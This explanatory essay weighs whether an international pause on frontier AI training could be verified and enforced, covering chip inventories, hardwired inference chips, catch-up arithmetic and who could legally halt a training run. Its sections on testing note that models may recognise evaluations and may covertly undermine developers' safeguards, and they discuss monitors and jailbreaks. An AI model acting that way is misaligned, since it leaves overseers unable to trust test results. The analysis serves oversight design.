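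The commercial stakes would make such an order very unpopular. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI. On the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, Intel's 6%, and those of SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder, 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). However, Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis told the newspaper that halting new development would not slow growth much, because companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

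Because AI models are easy to copy, a pause works much better before a dangerous one exists. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria likewise argued that a pause works much better before the bacteria exist. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants AI development halted. The largest openly available models are about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. If a company trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, it could not prove to a rival government that no copies remained.

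### The chips behind every large run

One argument that a pause could hold is that training a large AI system takes so much hardware that a company could hardly pretend to be using it for something else. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train its Astra model, at a site larger than Central Park.

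Very few firms make the equipment for producing these chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In an article in Mint, Fithian and two Berkeley colleagues note that each machine ships in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips.

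They could also check that they had done so. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for new factories, inspecting existing ones, and using satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that a factory has shut down. Inspectors in the biology cases never had anything this conspicuous to look for. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA depended on scientists' promises and on one supplier printing a warning on its enzymes.

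Checking what existing chips are doing is harder, because the same chip can be used to train a model or for inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simple rule for a short pause, requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference. For stronger assurance, inspectors could limit the fast connections between chips that large training runs depend on, or demand to see every job. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, rival states could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, though this would also end the services people already use.

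### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing what they call a hardwired pause. They would build the restriction into the chips, so that enforcement relied less on watching what people did with them. Fithian and Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher, explained the plan to Nautilus. It has six steps:

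1. The United States and China agree to pause, each on the condition that it can verify the other's compliance.
2. Governments find and register the vast majority of existing chips that can train frontier models, and verify that nobody is using them to do so.
3. Factories stop making training-capable chips. Governments enforce this through controls on sales of the chips, lithography machines and rare earths.
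4. Factories make inference-only chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Some could run only models that had passed safety standards.
5. As inference-only chips become plentiful, owners phase out the old ones, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.
6. The pause lasts for perhaps ten years. Scientists might still use training-capable chips for declared, open research at internationally governed sites.

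Inference-only chips are plausible because training repeatedly changes a model's numerical settings, while inference only reads them. A manufacturer can therefore build the settings into the circuits. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, already sells a chip with one of Meta's models built in, and claims it runs that model 74 times as fast as a standard Nvidia chip (AI Central's *Hardwired*). Nobody has published independent tests. The model is also small, with 8 billion settings, and such a chip becomes obsolete when a better model appears. A pause on new frontier models would remove much of that last drawback.

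Other inference chips are less secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners could probably adapt some current ones for training with little effort. It rates chips built only for inference as moderately feasible and one to four years away. Governments would have to monitor the old chips closely for at least that long, so a pause enforced by chip design would at first depend on inspectors, as an ordinary pause does.

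After the phase-out, the pause would be slow to undo. Anyone who wanted to train a frontier model would first have to get factories to make suitable chips again, which would give other countries time to notice. The work would stay stopped for a while even if governments changed their minds, which is a stronger default than any of the biology pauses had. The need to make new chips would also delay a restart that everyone had agreed was safe.

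### Could anyone find the existing chips?

Fithian thinks an inventory is feasible because chips leave a long paper trail. An American business that spends $10 million on computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities, because otherwise it would lose a large deduction.

This is true of owners who want the deduction, but smugglers have reason to avoid a record. *5G CATS* (2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business. His indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In such cases, investigators worked out months or years later where the chips had gone.

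If smuggled chips cost about $40,000 each, a billion dollars would buy 25,000. A year of smuggling at that rate would supply about as many chips as Astra's training run used, though the smuggled ones were probably less powerful and scattered among many buyers. To train a model on them, someone would have to gather them in one place or learn to train across several sites, and either would take time. An inventory doesn't have to include every chip, but omitting 100,000 would be serious.

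States could also hide chips. Barnett warns that some might stockpile them if they saw a prohibition coming, or might be unwilling to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centres. A long public negotiation would give states time to stockpile, so governments should probably start the inventory before they negotiate the pause.

Installed Nvidia computing power was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI figures in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). At that rate, more than half of the total is less than a year old, so recent sales records would account for most of it. But if governments wait two years to start tracking it, they will have about five times as much to find.

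China might get around restrictions on new production by building its own chipmaking machines. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025) cited a report that China had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. A prototype is far from a working industry, and Fithian says China still needs foreign components even for its second-best machines, but ten years might be enough time to close that gap. Supply controls could slow a superpower that refused to take part, but probably could not stop it for a decade, so the hardwired pause needs China's consent, as its supporters say.

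### The catch-up problem

Even a perfect inventory of hardware would become less useful as training methods improved, because effective computing power is the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. If efficiency triples each year while large runs are paused, the same hardware yields 9 times the effective computing power after two years, or 36 times if efficiency grows sixfold each year.

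The table also shows how many chips somebody would need to repeat a run that takes 100,000 chips today, using the same kind of chip for the same number of months.

| Length of pause | Gain at threefold a year | Chips needed | Gain at sixfold a year | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times | 33,000 | 6 times | 17,000 |
| 2 years | 9 times | 11,000 | 36 times | 2,800 |
| 3 years | 27 times | 3,700 | 216 times | 460 |
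| 5 years | 243 times | 410 | 7,776 times | 13 |

These runs would only reproduce a model that already exists. A cheat who wanted a model well beyond it, requiring ten times the computing power, would need ten times as many chips. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, that is about 4,100 chips after five years and about 17 after ten. At that rate, the hardwired pause could not last a decade unless the phase-out reached almost every old chip or something slowed the improvement in methods. Its supporters acknowledge in Mint that how long it could last depends on how fast training efficiency improves.

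By the same arithmetic, if companies had kept adding hardware at 2.3 times a year during a two-year pause, they would restart with about 48 times their original effective computing power at the threefold rate, and about 190 times at the sixfold rate. Much of the postponed progress could then happen quickly. A hardwired pause would largely prevent the hardware part of this jump, because the old chips would be gone, but researchers would still have the better methods.

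None of these rates of improvement is reliable. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and at 60 times, effective computing power would grow 3,600-fold during a two-year pause. Researchers also measured these rates while companies were competing fiercely and running larger experiments each year. A pause might slow the improvement, because nobody could check whether a method that worked on a small model also worked on a very large one, and there would be less commercial pressure to find better methods. But researchers could still use existing AI models to look for them.

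Barnett thinks a pause would also need some limits on research to hold for more than a few months. He suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them about their work. There are few enough of them that a government would struggle to recruit many for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But this monitoring would be far more intrusive than the pauses in biology, which stopped particular experiments and left people free to think about the rest. It would also fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

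A rapid catch-up after a pause might not be a disaster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month pause and finds that an early one lowers total risk, because it holds developers at a fairly harmless model and lets them pass the dangerous stages faster afterwards. A pause that starts after month 12.8 of the scenario raises the risk, because developers spend the extra year with a dangerous model. The paper assumes that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly danger, catching up could add risk, and this seems quite likely if people need time to notice problems.

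The prospect of a sudden advance in AI when training resumes could also make a pause hard to lift. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that people who expect such a jump may keep extending the pause, which makes the eventual jump bigger. Officials could reduce this danger by raising a limit on training in small steps.

### The incentive to defect

People who think a pause would fail usually start with the incentive to cheat. Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma because they may all be safer if everyone slows down, but whoever slows down alone risks losing. Stopping alone also sets a company back further as AI takes over more of the research. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that advises people on careers, gives the example of a company that pauses for a month while its competitor's AI does several months' worth of research.

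A national law could solve this problem between companies in one country, and many of them might welcome it. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September plan for a slower pace on the day he published it, according to *The Law of Stop*. But no authority could make both the United States and China obey. Muhammad Amir, who studies international security at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs essay that each country would have to slow down without knowing whether the other already had. He adds that inspectors cannot examine a model the way they would a nuclear reactor.

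Amir is right about models, but inspectors would mostly examine chips and data centres, which are more like reactors. Whether inspections could deter cheating depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would gain 30 by cheating and lose 50 if the other side found out and ended the agreement. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 60%. Supporters of the hardwired pause use this logic when they describe the agreement as a repeated game, in which a side that cheats for a quick gain loses the benefits of future cooperation.

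These odds would change during the pause. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower initially needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, but after two years it needs less than six, because both sides' computing power keeps growing. This leaves the leader less time to respond, so it needs more monitoring. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start.

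The exact months mean little, because the scenario's inputs are assumptions. But the scenario shows why stopping chip production matters, because computing power doubles every six months in it and a hardwired pause would remove most of that growth. Improvements in methods would still shorten the response time, but more slowly.

### What Washington and Beijing want

President Trump and China's state media rejected even the slower pace that Amodei proposed in September. Earlier American pressure had given China a reason to become self-sufficient. Amir writes that within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips that the controls were meant to block.

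However, American policy has not been entirely consistent with a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This may reflect Nvidia's commercial interests more than any wish for restraint. It also increases the number of chips in China that a future inventory would need to cover.

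Amodei objects that a full pause is infeasible, largely because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers a partial reply. Chinese models trail American ones by about six or seven months, but would trail by 13 or 14 if Chinese companies could not learn from American advances. They learn partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. American companies also have about 16 times as much computing power. So if the United States slowed down, China would probably slow down too.

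This is a good argument for a moderate American slowdown, which is all ChinaTalk uses it to support. It does not support an American halt lasting several years, because China would eventually catch up through its own research. Both countries would have to take part in a long pause, which would also address Amodei's fear.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes verifying compliance by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with access to their buildings, messages and work logs. Governments could do this without new technology. But inspectors who can read a company's messages can also learn its methods, and the country that is behind would learn more. American officials would probably find that hard to accept, though they might agree to inspectors who saw only the data centres.

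*AI breakout time* takes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent and argues that it collapsed for political reasons largely unrelated to its design. Even if that is right, an AI pause would face the same kind of politics. A ten-year pause would have to last through at least two American presidential elections, and the history of American virus policy suggests that a new administration can easily discard its predecessor's rules.

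Fithian and Holliday accept that political will may be the hardest part. Holliday thinks it could change within months if AI-assisted attacks crippled important infrastructure. Governments often act after a disaster, as the American government did after the laboratory accidents of 2014. A plan prepared beforehand would then be useful even if nobody would adopt it today.

### What the time would cost

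Amodei also calls a full pause undesirable because of the benefits new models would bring. The loss would be limited because existing models would keep running, and they might become cheaper to use if companies moved computing power from training to inference. But patients would wait longer for any treatment that only a better model could help find, and some would die waiting. The companies with the best models at the start could also become protected monopolies, as the supporters of the hardwired pause themselves warn.

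The best recent evidence on the time gained by a pause comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

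Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's more cautious overall range, 1.3 to 3 times, and its rough estimate that AI help accounted for 80% of the acceleration. METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that their best model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these quick answers as very weak evidence.

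Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it would have given others a roadmap for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about a company that decided what METR could publish.

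If the estimate is roughly right, a joint pause would now achieve more than before, but a company that paused alone would also lose more. METR also saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

A narrower option is to limit the use of AI in research. If AI help accounts for 80% of the acceleration, removing it would cut Anthropic's pace from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.2 times, without stopping any training. Both the 80% and the 1.9 are uncertain, and a ban on using AI in research would be hard to enforce, but the estimate suggests that limits on automated research could gain much of the time that people want from a pause, with fewer downsides. Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer something similar in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, and would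 have companies move resources away from the riskiest research once automation passed a set threshold.

The catch-up problem reduces both the harm and the benefit of a pause. If AI quickly returned to where it would have been anyway, people would have lost only a few years of better models, but the danger would also have been delayed only briefly. The lasting gain would be whatever researchers had learned about safety and whatever institutions governments had built in the meantime. A pause during which nobody does this work is therefore hard to justify on the one-more-month test, even if everyone complies.

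## What oversight would have to exist before AI training resumed?

Before AI training resumed after a pause, somebody would need the legal power to stop a dangerous training run. As of December 2026, none of the main bodies overseeing AI clearly has that power, though some can demand documents, test models or restrict a release. Ending a pause that was conditional on oversight would probably require a new law, trained staff and better tests.

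### Six jobs for a review body

The earlier pauses suggest that a review body must be able to do six things:

- define the covered work, so that a developer knows before starting a run whether it needs permission;
- sort the work by risk, so that ordinary runs don't wait in line with dangerous ones;
- review the riskiest runs in advance;
- inspect data centres, records and models;
- stop a run that breaks the rules or goes worse than expected;
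- revise the rules on a fixed schedule.

NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA did much of this, but it left inspection to the universities. An AI oversight body also needs secure funding, because work that requires its review is effectively banned if the body ceases to exist, as the Ethics Advisory Board did.

### What governments have so far

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and make them restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. However, the Act exempts research and development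 done before a model goes on the market.

Britain's AI Security Institute employs many specialists in testing frontier models, but it has no statutory right to access them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also depends on companies' cooperation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a presidential order from June that lets the government examine frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects CAISI to be responsible for any American regulation and wants Congress to fund it properly first.

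California, Illinois and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. California makes large developers publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three is known to let state officials halt a training run. Disclosure rules also depend on companies taking them seriously. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy as its real one.

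The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September is voluntary, although Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a review by each company's board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have agreed on standards to audit against.

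A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the companies to settle those dates. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out that when Trump announced the force in October, nothing the White House had released gave it a role in enforcing the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told AI companies to report incidents. The force's own report on AI's risks and opportunities is due in February 2027.

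The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The agreement could help each government learn about an accident quickly, but it does not let either inspect the other's data centres.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators come closest to doing the inspection job. Anthropic has given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company gave up the right to block what METR publishes, but can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Even so, Anthropic kept much of the key evidence out of METR's November report.

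OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

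Keeping evaluators independent is also difficult. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems right, since Accenture could lose much more than one evaluation contract by offending Anthropic.

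There are also very few evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners backed by decades of established practice. He thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. But under the present agreements, even a much larger team could not stop a training run and could only report its findings and hope that the company or the public acted on them.

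### Who could stop a training run?

| Body or arrangement | Legally binding? | Inspection | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | Can demand documents and access to a model | The sale or supply of a model in the EU |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Tests that companies allow | Nothing |
| CAISI | No | Tests that companies allow | Nothing, though its parent department controls exports |
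| State laws | Yes | Mostly reports from developers | No known power over training |
| White House accord | No | Auditors that companies hire | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | By contract | Internal systems, on agreed terms | Nothing |
| US-China channel | No | None | Nothing |

The Commission might argue that its power to demand safety measures covers further training of a model already on sale in Europe. Nobody has tested that argument, and it would not apply to a model that a company had never released.

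The US government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows how fast it can act, but it used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. Masnick (2026) writes that officials applied the controls after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A company that trains a model in America and shares it with no foreigners, including its own staff, may not be exporting anything, although it would have trouble training a model without those staff. A court could also order a company to stop causing an imminent danger, but someone would have to know about the training run and bring a case in time.

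Amodei's November proposal would fill this gap. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the law he wants could block both the training and the use of a model whose abilities passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.

Such a law is unlikely to pass soon. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, but after November's elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and about 250 representatives. Wiblin guesses only another shock as serious as the Hugging Face attack would change this. He suggests drafting good legislation now, because there would be little time to think carefully after a disaster.

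### Why tests make a weak condition

Even a reviewer with full legal authority would have to predict a model's abilities before anyone trains it. Developers can forecast some measurements fairly well, but those may be weak indicators of dangerous abilities. A reviewer who relied on perplexity, for instance, would have missed most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

Once a model exists, people can test it directly, but it may be too capable for the tests to measure. METR estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to half, based on the time a skilled person would need for the task. In May 2026 METR said its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached that range. A result at the top of the scale shows only that the model can do at least that much. Evaluators can write longer tasks,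 but these cost more and take longer to run, and the next model may soon be too capable for them as well.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and other researchers showed models a mixture of records from tests and records from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

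Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten would undermine its developer's safeguards if it had the chance. If the tests catch 70% of such models and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability that a model is one of them from 10% to about 3%. If the models recognise most of the tests, so that the tests catch only 20%, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%. Reviewers therefore need to know how good their tests are. They can partly learn this by training small models to misbehave and counting how many the tests catch, though it is uncertain how well the results apply to a much larger model.

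### A staged scheme, as an illustration

Tests alone cannot show that training is safe, so a reviewer would have to combine them with other evidence and let work resume gradually. The scheme below is an illustration that nobody has adopted, and its thresholds and times are invented.

1. **Capability threshold.** A run needs permission if the developer expects the model to beat every reviewed model at hacking, biology or AI research. Because that forecast may be wrong, a run also needs permission if it will use more computing power than any reviewed model did.
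2. **Safety case.** The developer explains why the run is safe enough, covering the behaviour of its previous model, protection against theft, and how quickly staff can shut the run down.
3. **Independent review.** The agency, rather than the developer, chooses the evaluators. They have 120 days to check the safety case and publish their conclusions.
4. **Resumption for one class.** Developers may use up to three times the computing power of a reviewed model, with familiar training methods and no internet access. They stop for tests at agreed points. Runs in which AI systems direct the research stay on hold.
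5. **Revision.** After six months, the agency tightens, keeps or relaxes each rule and publishes its reasons. If it misses the date, the rules stay in force and a substitute named in advance makes the decision.

The threshold is the hardest part to set with present evidence. Nobody can reliably predict danger from a test score or an amount of computing power, so the first figure would be partly a guess. It could still be useful if the agency revised it as results came in.

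Parts of the safety case are easier. Inspectors could run an unannounced drill to see whether staff can halt a run within 30 minutes, which OpenAI failed to do in September. Apollo's work at OpenAI also offers a model for the rest, because it will assess four specific claims:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
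- the model has not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims concern a model that already exists, so before a new training run, a developer can make them only about the previous model and argue that the next one will be similar.

There is also no agreement on how low a model's failure rate must be. A model that passes 3,000 independent tests could still misbehave about once in every 1,000 tasks, because a model with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over millions of tasks, that could mean thousands of failures. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the model can access and how much damage one failure could do.

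The main obstacles to independent review are staff and time. Apollo's pilot will take six people four months, or 24 person-months, and it is one of four assessments. If the others are as large, a full review would take 96 person-months, and ten reviews a year would need 80 full-time evaluators. A government could afford that, but finding 80 qualified people with no ties to the companies would be difficult. The pilot will also take longer than the 60 to 90 day waiting period Amodei proposed.

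In the resumption step, nobody knows whether a threefold increase is small enough to be safe. Stopping to test reduces this risk, as long as the model's abilities don't jump between stops and the tests still work. In the revision step, the agency would have data from the resumed runs, but six months without an accident would prove little if an accident was unlikely in any six months.

### Companies as judges

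Somebody has to decide whether a safety case is good enough. Companies know their models best and can act at once, as their pauses in 2026 showed. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf's objection to giving Amodei so much power doesn't depend on doubting his sincerity.

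Companies that decide separately may also reach different conclusions. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit).

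An industry body could set common standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may let companies create one. Such a body is usually compared to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. An industry body could start sooner than an agency that needs a new law. But the same few companies would write the rules and judge whether they had met them, so an outsider would need the power to overrule them.

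### A national agency and its critics

A national agency could have legal force, but David Sacks expects it to be slow and captured. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls even the industry body a disguised government regulator and a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that models would have to wait for approval, China would win the race, and large companies would come to control the regulator.

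The delay is a real risk, and a deadline for each review would limit it. Capture is harder to prevent, because the agency would need experts who had worked for the companies and might want to return. Making officials wait before taking a job with a company they had reviewed would help, but it would make recruitment harder. The Decoder describes a useful proposal from Anthropic to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no company can choose the most lenient one. Critics can fairly note that a leading company is again proposing its own rules, but this proposal would reduce the company's control.

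Brivael Le Pogam objects that nobody would check the official who could switch the work off. In the June suspension, the company that reported the jailbreak, Amazon, was a large investor in Anthropic and also developed its own models. There is no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a competitor could use a similar report to stop a rival's work, and an official could suspend work to punish a company the president disliked.

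A law could treat two kinds of stop differently. High-risk runs would be barred until the agency approved them. An official's emergency order against a particular run would lapse after, say, 14 days unless an independent panel renewed it. The official would have to publish reasons, with secrets removed, and the company could appeal to a court. The official could then act in a crisis but could not keep a company closed indefinitely.

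### An international body

National agencies may favour their own companies, and the dangers cross borders. An international body could check that countries were applying the same limits, though it would have trouble deciding individual cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such a body, inspects nuclear material and reports violations, while national regulators decide which reactors may operate. AI could use the same division, with American and Chinese agencies approving training runs at home and international inspectors confirming that nobody had started an unapproved one. But the September agreement between the two governments includes no inspections, so this arrangement would have to start almost from nothing.

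### A citizens' assembly

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a much wider group of decision-makers in August 2026. She is a political theorist who helped develop the case for citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people who study a question and make recommendations. Her plan has three stages:

1. AI systems ask people around the world what they want AI to do and never to do, and produce a draft within months.
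2. People discuss and improve the draft online, with AI systems helping to run the discussions.
3. Local and national assemblies debate the main questions, and a global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the text.

Some evidence suggests that consultation on this scale is possible. Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, and Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 users in one week. But companies that consult the public about AI through their own products have a conflict of interest, because they want to keep building it. Landemore also cites an *Economist* investigation that found AI models often express more extreme values than the average person surveyed in 88 countries. Weinberg (2026), writing for Carnegie California, argues that democratic institutions cannot yet properly govern public deliberation that uses AI.

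Landemore's assembly would write a non-binding constitution for AI, which she compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It would not decide whether a particular training run could start. That is probably the right division, because a few hundred citizens could not check a safety case in the time available. Some engineers could, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. The assembly could recommend that level of risk, or answer Altman's question about how much smarter than people AI should become. A legislature would have to adopt its answer before any agency could enforce it.
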